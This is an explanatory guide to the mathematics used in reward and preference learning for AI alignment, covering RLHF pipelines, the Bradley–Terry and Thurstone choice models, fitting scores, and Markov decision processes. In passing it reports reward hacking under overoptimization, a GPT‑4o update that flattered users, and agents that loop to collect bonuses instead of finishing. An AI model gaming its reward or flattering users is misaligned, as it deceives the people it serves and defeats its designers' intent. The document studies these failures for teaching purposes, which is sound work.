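# Mathematics to learn before working on reward and preference learning in AI alignment

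## What reward and preference learning involves, and where mathematics enters

Reward learning and preference learning are methods for training an AI system when nobody can write its goal down as a formula. People judge examples of the system's behaviour, a statistical model learns to predict those judgements, and the system learns to behave in ways the model scores highly. Researchers first developed the approach on simulated robots and Atari games. It became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and named the technique as part of its training. The mathematics comes from fields rarely taught together in one degree: the statistics of choice, sequential decision-making, optimisation, learning theory, the economics of utility, and voting.

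In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can, and someone has to supply that reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the harder example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The programmer would have to express success as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often leads to behaviour that earns the reward without doing what the programmer intended. People can still recognise a good result, so the researchers showed them pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. About an hour of these answers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

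Human judgement is too slow to be used directly as the reward, because the system may need thousands of hours of practice. Christiano and colleagues collected human judgements on less than 1 per cent of the system's interactions and used them to fit a reward model, a learned function that gives a response or a course of action a single score meant to reflect human judgement. The reward model then scored all the practice. Most of the mathematics in this field concerns the effects of using a fitted score in place of a person's judgement.

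### From comparisons to a trained policy

The standard recipe for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual reference is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described OpenAI's InstructGPT. They began with GPT-3, which had learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and trained it further on answers that people had written to about 13,000 prompts. A policy gives the probability of each possible response, so a language model is itself a policy. The model at this point, before preference training, is called the reference policy. Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, describes how current recipes repeat and reorder the stages that follow, but those stages are still recognisable.

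The first step is to collect comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Records of which option a person chose are called preference data. Researchers commonly assume, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) spells out, that an unobservable true reward produced the choices through some probabilistic rule. Under the most common rule, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so no amount of this data can determine the zero point. Ouyang and colleagues set it by convention, shifting the scores until the human-written answers averaged zero. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a person answers at random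 10 per cent of the time, since people make mistakes even when one option is far better. Studying probability theory and models of choice teaches a student what such assumptions imply.

The next step is to fit the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues took a language model, removed its final layer and trained it to output one number per response, with higher numbers for the responses that labellers preferred. The number of pairs can overstate how much data there is, because pairs from one ranking are highly correlated. When the team shuffled all the pairs together as if they were separate observations, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons their reward models did barely better than chance, whatever their size. That minimum may not hold in other set-ups.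 In one set of experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), 43,008 pairs were enough for a model of 3 billion parameters, but the smaller models needed twice as many before their scores were accurate enough to use. Statistical learning theory explains why the amount of data needed varies and what it depends on.

Then the policy trains against the reward model. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The objective also subtracts a penalty for drift from the reference policy, which practitioners measure with the KL divergence, the average log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities. (Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the policy on preference data without a separate reward model.)

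Optimising against an imperfect score favours its errors, because the highest-scoring of many candidate responses is likely to be one that the reward model overrates. As Gao and colleagues increased the optimisation, true quality rose for a while and then fell, even as the reward model's score kept rising. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports a similar decline under DPO. Something similar reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By the company's account, which Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quoted, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the changes weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery.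 One defence is the strength of the drift penalty, which practitioners mostly set by trial and error. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used a coefficient of 0.05 in most runs and 0.0325 with larger reward models, on the reasoning that a better score can tolerate more optimisation. Optimisation theory can at least explain how the coefficient trades reward against drift.

Finally, someone has to evaluate the result. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to compare outputs on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, and the labellers preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Labellers who had produced none of the training data ranked the models in much the same way. But the training labellers agreed with each other only about 73 per cent of the time, and because of cost, most comparisons went to only one labeller. The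 score represented the preferences of mostly English-speaking contractors in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. ChatGPT later had 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that "a single default can't capture every preference." When labellers disagree, fitting one score amounts to a rule for combining their votes, even if no one chose the rule deliberately. Social choice theory studies such rules, while utility theory studies the prior question of whether even one person's preferences fit on a single scale.

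Training on verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as a known answer or a suite of software tests. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), this shifts the main difficulty from estimating a hidden score to finding rare successes among a vast number of possible responses. This kind of training doesn't need the choice model, but the objective in *DéjàQ* (2026) still contains an expectation, a KL penalty and a Markov decision process (a model of sequential choice). Tasks that depend on taste or context still need preference data.

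### The assumed floor

All of this rests on some first- and second-year university mathematics, drawn from linear algebra, calculus and probability. A student should have the following before starting:

- Vectors and gradients: a vector is an ordered list of numbers, such as a model's parameters, and a gradient is the vector of a function's slopes, one for each parameter.
- Expectation and conditional probability: an expectation is an average weighted by probability, and a conditional probability is the chance of one thing given another, such as the next token given the prompt.
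- Logarithms: they turn products into sums, so the log-probability of a whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.
- The logistic function: 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number z into a probability, with z = 0 giving one half.
- Maximum likelihood: the practice of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable.

Training on a single comparison uses all the mathematics listed. Suppose a reward model scores the response a labeller preferred at 1.2 and the rejected one at 0.4. The logistic function turns the difference of 0.8 into a predicted probability of 0.69 that the labeller would prefer the first response. Maximum likelihood training raises this probability, or equivalently lowers its negative logarithm, the loss, which is 0.37 here. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is −(1 − 0.69) = −0.31, so a training step increases the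 difference. If the predicted probability were already 0.99, the slope would be only −0.01 and the step would change little. The gradient gives the corresponding adjustment for each parameter, and the loss for the full dataset is the average over all comparisons.

Lambert's refresher slides for his course, *Course Prereqs*, assume about this much background, along with basic fluency in PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks. Stanford's textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) has similar minimum prerequisites.

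### Three kinds of work

How much mathematics a person needs beyond the minimum depends on the work. Implementing training requires the least. A typical task is to compute how far the policy has drifted from the reference policy. For each position in the text, the network returns one score per token in its vocabulary. The programmer converts these scores to log-probabilities, matches each position with the token that came next, and sums those tokens' log-probabilities over the response. A mask of ones and zeros excludes the prompt and any padding from the sum. Lambert warns that masking mistakes raise no error, so the program runs but the model trains on the wrong tokens. Subtracting the reference policy's sum, computed the same way, gives the log-ratio for one response. Averaging this log-ratio over many responses sampled from the policy estimates the KL divergence.

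A KL divergence can never be negative, but estimating it with the log-ratio for a sampled response can give a negative number. If the policy gives the response half the probability that the reference policy gives it, the log-ratio is log ½, or −0.69. Much RLHF code therefore uses r − 1 − log r, where r is the reference policy's probability divided by the policy's. In the example, r is 2 and the estimate is 0.31. This estimate is never negative, and it is still right on average because r averages exactly 1 over samples from the policy, so the added r − 1 averages zero. Implementation requires roughly the mathematical depth needed to follow this argument. Someone without it may spend a day looking for a nonexistent bug or miss a real one.

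Experiments on reward models require more statistics. Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how true quality changes under optimisation, but human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised against a small model while recording the large model's score. One of their methods was best-of-n, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of this procedure is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the large model's score followed d(α − βd), a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). They chose this form using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment to 60,000,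 so the later data tested a prediction.

Mathematics also let them rule out one explanation for the fall in the true score. Suppose the reward model's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Then the expected true score would rise by a fixed fraction of any rise in the reward model's score. That fraction is the variance of the true score divided by the sum of the true score's variance and the noise's variance, or one half if the two variances are equal. Because the fraction is positive, the expected true score would never fall as the reward model's score rose. The true score did fall, so either the noise was not normally distributed or something besides noise was involved. An experimenter who doesn't know conditional expectation could plot the same curve but could not draw this inference.

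Proving results takes the most mathematics. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how much true reward any training method could gain from M comparisons and a drift of at most K, measured as KL divergence. In their model, the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from one normal distribution with standard deviation s, the reference policy picks responses without regard to reward, and the pairs for comparison are fixed in advance. A standard inequality limits how much an average can change when the underlying distribution changes by K. It implies that the gain is at most K/t + ts²/2 for every positive number t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/s, where it equals s√(2K).

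A separate argument gives the limit from data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best estimate of the reward for any response outside the data is the average. No method can therefore achieve a higher expected reward than the expected maximum of 2M normal draws, which grows very slowly with M. In the simplest case, where every response is a candidate answer to every prompt, the limit is s√(2 log(1 + 2M)). Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 37 per cent.

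Such a proof requires moment generating functions, information inequalities and the behaviour of Gaussian maxima. It also requires a construction showing that some dataset and policy come close to the bound, because a bound far above anything attainable would be of little use. Judging the assumptions matters as much as proving the bound. If rewards are independent, a comparison carries no information about responses outside the data, yet a reward model is meant to generalise to them. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the predicted curve in experiments, using a reward model of 70 billion parameters in place of human labellers. For the smallest reward model they trained, with noiseless labels, growth proportional to √(log M) accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak reward, compared with 99.0 per cent for log M and 57.1 per cent for M, so the results for that model barely distinguish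 the theorem's curve from log M.

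## Probability and models of human choice

A labeller who compares the same two answers twice may choose differently the second time. Choice models use this inconsistency to estimate the gap between the answers' scores, relative to the noise in people's choices. The gap is large if A beats B almost every time and small if A wins only slightly more than half the time. A researcher who understands this inference can put an error bar on a score and recognise data that no set of scores would fit.

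### Where the Bradley–Terry formula comes from

A random utility model assumes that a person gives each option a fixed score plus random noise and picks the option with the highest total. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed this in 1927. The choice of noise distribution determines the model, and Gumbel noise gives the Bradley–Terry model. A Gumbel variable falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)), and its density curve looks like a lopsided bell with a longer tail on the high side.

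The derivation needs only first-year calculus. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) presents it alongside many others. Let u_A and u_B be the two scores, and let a = e^(u_A) and b = e^(u_B).

1. B's total falls below x with probability exp(−b e^(−x)).
2. A's total has density a e^(−x) exp(−a e^(−x)), which is the derivative of the matching expression for A.
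3. A wins when its total is x and B's is lower. Multiplying the two expressions and integrating over x gives ∫ a e^(−x) exp(−(a + b) e^(−x)) dx.
4. Substituting t = e^(−x) turns this into the integral of a e^(−(a + b)t) from zero to infinity, which equals a/(a + b).

Dividing top and bottom by a gives 1/(1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B))), the logistic function of the score difference.

The Gumbel distribution has a psychological explanation, which Hamilton and colleagues trace to a 1967 paper by Thompson and Singh. The paper supposes that a sensation results from many small stimuli. The noise is approximately normal if a person responds to the average of the stimuli, and approximately Gumbel, for many common kinds of stimulus, if they respond to the strongest one. Using the model for labellers who read chatbot answers doesn't require believing this explanation. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, calls the model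 "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and it stayed in use because it worked in early RLHF.

Thurstone assumed normal noise. The probability that A wins is then Φ((u_A − u_B)/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two noise terms. Fitted scores from the Gumbel and normal models are on different scales. Standard Gumbel noise has a variance of π²/6, by the formula in TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, so the difference of two such terms has a standard deviation of 1.81, whereas users of Thurstone's model often set s to 1. Apart from scale, the fits are usually very similar, according to Hamilton and colleagues.

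The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models differ most for lopsided pairs. Suppose A beats B 95 per cent of the time and B beats C 95 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that C will beat A about once in 360 comparisons, and Thurstone's model about once in 2,000. A labeller who clicks the wrong button on an easy pair therefore distorts the fitted scores more under Thurstone's model. Under that model, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the score difference grows without limit as an answer becomes more surprising, while under Bradley–Terry its size never exceeds 1.

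### Fitting scores to comparisons

Let n_ij be the number of comparisons between options i and j, w_ij the number that i won, and p_ij the model's probability that i wins. The log-likelihood adds up the log-probabilities of all the recorded choices, with one term per pair:

ℓ = Σ [w_ij log p_ij + (n_ij − w_ij) log(1 − p_ij)]

Raising u_i changes log p_ij at the rate 1 − p_ij and changes log(1 − p_ij) at the rate −p_ij. Adding these up over i's opponents gives the gradient:

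∂ℓ/∂u_i = Σ_j (w_ij − n_ij p_ij)

The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to option i's score is the number of times i won minus the number of wins the model predicts. Fitting raises the score of an option that wins more than predicted, lowers the score of one that wins less, and stops when the two numbers match for every option. Stanford's lecture slides show that the Elo rating system in chess applies the same rule after each game, changing a player's rating in proportion to the result minus the predicted probability. The log-likelihood is concave in the scores, so a fitting program can't get stuck at a local maximum that is lower than the global one. This guarantee is lost when a neural network computes the scores, because they depend nonlinearly on the network's parameters.

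Suppose that among three answers to one prompt, A beats B in 30 of 40 comparisons and B beats C in 24 of 40. With only these two pairs, the model can match both win rates exactly. The A–B gap is log(0.75/0.25) = log 3 = 1.10, and the B–C gap is log(0.6/0.4) = log 1.5 = 0.41. Adding them gives an A–C gap of log 4.5 = 1.50, so the model predicts that A beats C 82 per cent of the time, although nobody has compared the two. Multiplying the odds of 3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1 gives the same answer, 4.5 to 1. Thurstone's model also predicts 82 per cent.

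Forty comparisons don't give a very precise estimate of a gap. The expected number of wins is np, and the rate at which it changes with the gap, np(1 − p), is the Fisher information. When this rate is high, even a small error in the gap would noticeably change the expected number of wins, so the data give a more precise estimate. The standard error is approximately one over the square root of the information. For A–B, the information is 40 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 7.5 and the standard error is 0.37. For B–C, the information is 9.6 and the standard error is 0.32. The variances add, so the standard error of the A–C gap is 0.49. An approximate 95 per cent interval for A's win rate against C runs from 63 to 92 per cent. This is a good first exercise because a student can check all the numbers by hand.

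### When the prediction fails

Suppose the researcher now collects 40 comparisons of A with C. If A wins 28, or 70 per cent, the result is about 1.1 standard errors from the prediction, allowing for error in both the prediction and the new data, which is no cause for concern. If A wins only 18, the gap is 2.9 standard errors, which would occur by chance roughly once in 300 tries if the model were right.

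More plausible explanations are that labellers judged A and B on accuracy but A and C on length, or that different people judged different pairs. A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, and no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains this limitation by counting parameters. Three options have three pairwise win rates but only two free score differences, so under the model any two rates determine the third, and the observed third rate can be used to test the model. With 100 options there are 4,950 rates and only 99 free differences.

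The fitting program will still return scores, without a warning. When every pair is compared equally often, the model ranks options by total wins, and here A has 48, C has 38 and B has 34. It therefore ranks C above B and gives B a 47 per cent chance of beating C, although B beat C 24 to 16.

Reward-model datasets rarely contain 40 judgements of one pair, so researchers need to check predicted probabilities across many pairs at once. Stanford's slides recommend checking calibration by grouping held-out comparisons by predicted probability and seeing whether the choices predicted at 70 per cent happen 70 per cent of the time. A model can be calibrated on average and still be wrong about particular pairs, so it's worth collecting repeated judgements on at least a few triples.

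### Choosing the next comparison

Each comparison contributes p(1 − p) to the information about the gap between its two options. This is 0.25 when the options are evenly matched and 0.0475 when one wins 95 per cent of the time, so about five lopsided comparisons give as much information as one even comparison. This suggests collecting comparisons between closely matched options, such as B and C, the closest pair in the example.

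But the rule doesn't account for what the researcher already knows. Stanford's textbook covers several criteria for choosing queries, including D-optimality, which maximises the determinant of the information matrix for all the scores together. For a single extra comparison, this means multiplying p(1 − p) by the current variance of the gap and choosing the pair with the largest product. The table applies this criterion to the original data, before anyone has compared A with C.

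| Next comparison | Predicted win rate | p(1 − p) | Variance of the gap | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.133 | 0.025 |
| B with C | 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.104 | 0.025 |
| A with C | 0.82 | 0.149 | 0.238 | 0.035 |

A–C is the first pair to collect more comparisons for, even though each one carries the least information by itself. If the goal is to know the A–C gap, 40 more comparisons of A with C would cut its standard error from 0.49 to 0.31, while 40 more of A with B would cut it only to 0.41. Comparing A with C is also the only way to test whether scores fit at all. The formula doesn't count this benefit because it assumes that the model is correct.

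### What the scores leave open

Comparisons determine the scores only up to an added constant, so the zero point is a convention. Fang and colleagues note that setting one zero point is enough to fix all the scores only if a chain of comparisons connects every option to every other.

Language-model data usually fail this condition, because labellers compare only answers to the same prompt. No chain of comparisons connects an answer about tax law to a poem about the sea. The data therefore leave a separate constant free for each prompt, and the network's design and training determine the values of those constants. If a reward model gives the tax answer 3 and the poem 1, the comparisons provide no evidence that the tax answer is better. A team that discards every answer scoring below 2, whatever the prompt, is relying on comparisons across prompts that labellers never made.

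Maximum likelihood can also produce infinite scores. If A beats D in all five of their comparisons and neither is compared with anything else, widening the gap between their scores always makes the data more probable, so no finite gap is optimal. A finite solution exists only if, however the options are divided into two groups, some option in each group has beaten an option in the other. Fang and colleagues credit this result to Ford (1957). A common remedy is to subtract a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squared scores from the log-likelihood, which is equivalent to assuming in advance that scores follow a normal distribution around zero. With λ = 1, the gap between A and D is 1.63, which gives A a predicted win rate of 84 per cent.

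If every response in an RLHF dataset had its own free score, this problem would be very common, because a response that appears in only one comparison has either won or lost all its comparisons. A reward model avoids the problem partly because one network scores all the responses and can't adjust each score separately. Lambert notes that practitioners also typically train on the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

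### Luce's axiom and the red bus

The Gumbel calculation extends to larger sets of options. The probability of choosing option i is e^(u_i) divided by the sum of e^(u_j) over all options j. Language models use the same formula to turn token scores into probabilities. In the example, the strengths e^(u) of A, B and C are in the ratio 4.5 to 1.5 to 1, so someone choosing among all three would pick A 64 per cent of the time. The odds of B against C are 1.5 to 1 whether or not A is available.

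R. Duncan Luce made this property an axiom in 1959. Under the axiom, known as independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), adding or removing other options doesn't change the relative odds of two options. According to Stanford's *Conclusion*, IIA reduces an exponentially large space of possible preferences to a set of parameters that grows only linearly with the number of options. It also gives a formula for rankings, the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices from the remaining options. The probability of the order A, B, C is 0.64 × 0.60, or 39 per cent. Teams that split rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, can still estimate scores, but their standard errors will be too small if they treat the pairs as independent.

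The usual counterexample involves buses, and *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) gives a version credited to the economist Gérard Debreu. Half of travellers prefer red buses and half prefer blue. If two companies run red buses and travellers are evenly divided between those companies, every pair of options is evenly matched. The formula therefore gives each option a third of the travellers, so red buses together get two-thirds. But a second red bus gives nobody who prefers blue a reason to switch, so the sensible prediction is half for blue and a quarter for each red bus.

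The error comes from the derivation's assumption that the noise for each option is independent. Someone with an unusual liking for one red bus will like the other too, and the same is true of two paraphrases of one chatbot answer. IIA can also fail for a population whose members each obey it but have different tastes. Stanford's textbook emphasises this limitation, which matters whenever a company pools its annotators' choices.

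### What pairwise data cannot reveal

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that pairwise comparisons cannot determine the means and covariances in a version of Thurstone's model with correlated noise terms, so these comparisons alone are not enough to repair the model by estimating the correlations. This version has a mean score for each option and a covariance matrix, which records how much each option's appeal varies between people and which options people tend to like together. For any three or more options, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances give exactly the same pairwise win rates, even after fixing the arbitrary zero and unit of measurement.

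In the simplest case, all the means are equal. Every pair then splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are, so you can't learn the correlations from pairwise comparisons, however many you collect. For example, pairwise data look the same whether the two red buses are near-copies or have nothing in common. The two cases differ in a three-way choice. If the buses are near-copies, each gets a quarter of the choices and the third option gets half. If they have nothing in common, each option gets a third.

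Counting unknowns makes the general result plausible. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairwise rates, but the means and covariances contain n − 2 more free numbers than that. Three options, for example, give three observed rates and four unknowns. Asking people to pick the best of three options supplies the missing information. The probability of the ranking i, j, k equals the probability that j beats k minus the probability that j is the best of the three, so pairwise and best-of-three data together give the probabilities of all six rankings.

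Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that these probabilities uniquely determine the means and covariances. Removing the arbitrary constant turns three scores into a point in a plane, which three lines divide into six wedges, one per ranking. The pairwise rates determine how far the centre of the distribution lies from each line. Once the plane is rescaled to make the noise equal in all directions, those distances and the probability in a wedge determine the angle between the wedge's lines. The angles give the covariance. For more than three options, the proof combines overlapping triples. Most researchers can skip the geometry if they understand the equal-means case, which is enough to show that a dataset lacks the required information.

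The method needs a number of rankings proportional to n²/ε², up to logarithmic factors, to estimate every mean and covariance to within ε. A matching lower bound shows that no method could improve much on this dependence on n or ε. But the guarantee also contains the factor γ^(−24), where γ is the smallest probability of any ranking of any three options, and halving γ multiplies that factor by about 17 million. The result therefore establishes that the problem is solvable in principle, but it isn't useful for deciding how much data to collect.

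The experiments support this. Each model was given a person's ranking of four options and had to predict that person's choice between two others. On artificial data with equal means and strong correlations, the model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79 per cent of the time, while the standard logistic model and the correlated model trained on pairs were both right 50 per cent of the time. On real ratings of sushi, jokes and films, the best-of-three model beat the logistic model by at most a couple of percentage points, and usually not at all, because some options were more popular than others. The correlated model trained on pairs mostly did worse than the logistic model. None of these datasets contained comparisons of chatbot answers.

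Correlations mattered more when the team used the models to choose a set of options. For the best two-item sushi menu, the logistic model picked fatty tuna and tuna, which appeal to much the same people. The correlated model replaced the fatty tuna with sea urchin, which divides opinion but appeals to people who don't care for tuna. A company that offers users several different answers or personalities faces a similar choice, but one that trains a single policy to give a single answer has less reason to collect three-way data.

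### Noise, bias and other kinds of feedback

People also reveal preferences by demonstrating a task, correcting a robot or switching it off. A rule called Boltzmann rationality covers all of these. Under this rule, the probability of a choice is proportional to e^(βr), where r is the choice's reward and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β = 0 choices are random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model with scores βr.

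Jeon and colleagues built on this rule in 2020 in a framework called reward-rational choice. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives its formulas. The researcher specifies the options the person had and the behaviour each one stands for. When someone stops a robot, the options are to intervene or to do nothing. Intervening stands for a run in which the robot stays where it halted, and doing nothing stands for the run it would have completed. A correction is a choice between the corrected movement and the original. A demonstration is a series of choices, one per step, in which r becomes the total future reward that an action leads to.

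This puts different kinds of feedback on a common scale, so researchers can compare how informative they are. Larian and colleagues did this in a small simulated environment. With five pieces of each kind of feedback, demonstrations ruled out the most candidate rewards, because each demonstration implies that the chosen actions were better than many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most. Both results assume that β is infinite, meaning that people never make mistakes, and an error-prone demonstrator could easily change the ranking.

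In practice, a researcher has to choose β, and one kind of data often can't determine it. Predictions about comparisons depend only on the product βr, so doubling β and halving every reward leaves them unchanged. The choice matters when a researcher combines data sources or fixes the scale of the rewards in advance. Suppose a demonstrator takes a wrong turn that is 2 units worse than the right one. With β = 1, the model gives such a slip a probability of about one in eight, so seeing it barely changes the estimated reward. With β = 5, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, so the estimate will tend to shift toward rewards that make the wrong turn a good choice. If β is too low, the model attributes deliberate choices to error.

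No value of β can represent a consistent bias. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) lists two departures from rationality besides noise: people can't distinguish options of nearly equal value, and they may have several conflicting goals. Labellers can also favour features that have nothing to do with quality. If they add 0.5 to the score of the longer of two equally good answers, the longer answer wins 62 per cent of the time. With ten thousand such comparisons, the estimated gap in quality would be 0.50, with a standard error of 0.02, even though the true gap is zero.

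Researchers can separate some biases from labellers' preferences. If labellers favour whichever answer appears first, a researcher can show the same pair in both orders. Suppose A wins 80 per cent of the time when it comes first and 60 per cent when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41. Half their sum, 0.90, is the preference for A over B without the order effect, and half their difference, 0.49, is the advantage of coming first.

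Length is harder to handle because it is a property of the answer and stays the same in every comparison. Fang and colleagues note that a model can absorb the effect of any such fixed property into the answer's score, so separating length from quality requires extra assumptions. One option is to assume that length never contributes to quality and subtract its estimated effect, but this penalises answers that are long because the question required it. Stanford's *CS329H Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2026) covers style control, which deals with features like length, in its fourteenth session and bounded rationality in its fifteenth, long after students have learned to fit scores. In a shorter course, at least the length example should come earlier, in the week when students first fit a reward model.

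## Markov decision processes and what behaviour reveals about reward

The choice models in the last section treat each judgement in isolation. But a robot's turn or a chatbot's next word changes what can happen afterwards, and an action that brings no reward now may lead to reward later. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes choices of this kind. Reward learning uses only a small part of MDP theory: a few definitions, one recursive equation, one gradient, and an account of which reward functions lead to the same behaviour. A student can leave most of a reinforcement learning textbook, including exploration strategies and convergence proofs, until a project needs it.

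### Return and value

An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a distribution of starting states, a reward R(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. The return is the total reward, with later rewards discounted:

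G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and follows the policy from then on. The Bellman equation splits this into the immediate reward and everything after it:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the policy's actions, or the maximum if the policy is optimal. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than what the policy does on average.

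One small example illustrates almost everything that follows. In state s, an agent can either finish, which ends the episode with a reward of 1, or visit a checkpoint, from which the only move leads back to s. The discount factor is 0.9. If visiting the checkpoint earns no reward, visiting it once and then finishing is worth 0.9² = 0.81, so the agent should finish at once. The optimal value is 1 at s and 0.9 at the checkpoint, and the advantage of visiting the checkpoint from s is 0.81 − 1 = −0.19.

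### A language model as an MDP

There are two ways to describe a language model as a Markov decision process. In Lambert's refresher slides, each token is one step. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the state. The reward usually comes only at the end. The other way is to treat the whole response as a single action, chosen once per prompt. There are then no later states, so the Bellman equation isn't needed.

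The two descriptions give a response the same probability and the same total reward if the discount is 1. With a discount of 0.99 per token, the reward for a 500-token response would shrink to less than 1 per cent of its score, and a policy could gain a great deal just by writing shorter responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that practitioners set the discount to 1 because they are optimising the complete response.

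The choice of description matters when an algorithm assigns credit. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind much early RLHF, usually trains an extra network to estimate the value at every token, so each token gets its own advantage. Simpler algorithms give every token in a response the same advantage. Students often confuse this with the separate decision of how to average the loss, and Lambert (2026) explains the difference in *Q&A 1*. Suppose a batch contains one answer of 10 tokens and one of 100. Averaging within each answer first gives the two answers equal weight, while averaging over all 110 tokens gives the longer answer ten times as much weight. A programmer has to make this decision even when each response has only one reward.

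### The policy gradient

We can't differentiate the reward directly with respect to the model's parameters, because no gradient passes back through a sampled token. The log-derivative trick avoids this problem. Let τ be a trajectory (a full sequence of states and actions) with probability p(τ) and total reward R(τ).

1. The objective is the expected reward, J = Σ p(τ)R(τ), summed over all trajectories.
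2. Only p depends on the parameters, so ∇J = Σ ∇p(τ)R(τ).
3. Since ∇log p = ∇p/p, we can replace ∇p with p∇log p. The sum is then an expectation again, ∇J = E[R(τ)∇log p(τ)], which sampling can estimate.
4. The log-probability of a trajectory is the sum of the log-probabilities of its starting state, its actions and its transitions. Only the actions' terms depend on the parameters, which leaves ∇J = E[R(τ) Σ ∇log π(a|s)], where π is the policy and the sum runs over the steps.

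The transition terms drop out, so the algorithm doesn't need a model of the environment. It needs the reward model's scores but not its gradient.

A useful exercise is to check the policy gradient formula on two equally likely actions with rewards 1 and 0. If the probabilities come from a softmax over two logits, the derivative of log π with respect to the first logit is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the first action and −0.5 for the second. This component of the policy gradient is therefore 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 × (−0.5) = 0.25. Differentiating the expected reward directly gives the same answer, since it equals the first action's probability π₁, whose derivative is π₁(1 − π₁) = 0.25.

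The same example shows why implementations subtract a baseline from the reward. A single sample gives an estimate of either 0.5 or 0, and only their average, 0.25, is correct. Subtracting 0.5 from both rewards changes the estimates to 0.5 × 0.5 and (−0.5) × (−0.5), so every sample gives 0.25. If the rewards were 101 and 100, the estimates without a baseline would be 50.5 and −50. Their average would still be 0.25, but a training run would need very many samples to estimate it accurately.

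This matters for reward models because comparisons between responses leave an arbitrary constant in the scores for each prompt. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out samples several responses to a prompt and subtracts from each one's reward the average reward of the others, so any constant they all share cancels. Leaving out a response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that response, so the gradient estimate stays correct on average.

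### A bonus worth collecting forever

Suppose the designer of the checkpoint task wants to encourage progress and adds a reward of 0.2 for reaching the checkpoint. Each loop takes two steps, so the value of looping forever satisfies V = 0.2 + 0.81V, which gives V = 0.2/0.19 ≈ 1.05. Finishing is worth only 1, so the optimal agent never finishes.

A smaller bonus would fix this case, since the agent gains from looping only when the bonus exceeds 0.19. But with a discount of 0.99 the threshold falls to about 0.02, and it approaches zero as the discount approaches 1. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment with the same mistake. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but did not punish it for cycling away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. The same problem can arise when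 language models write reward functions. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated per-step bonuses can favour delaying the end of a task.

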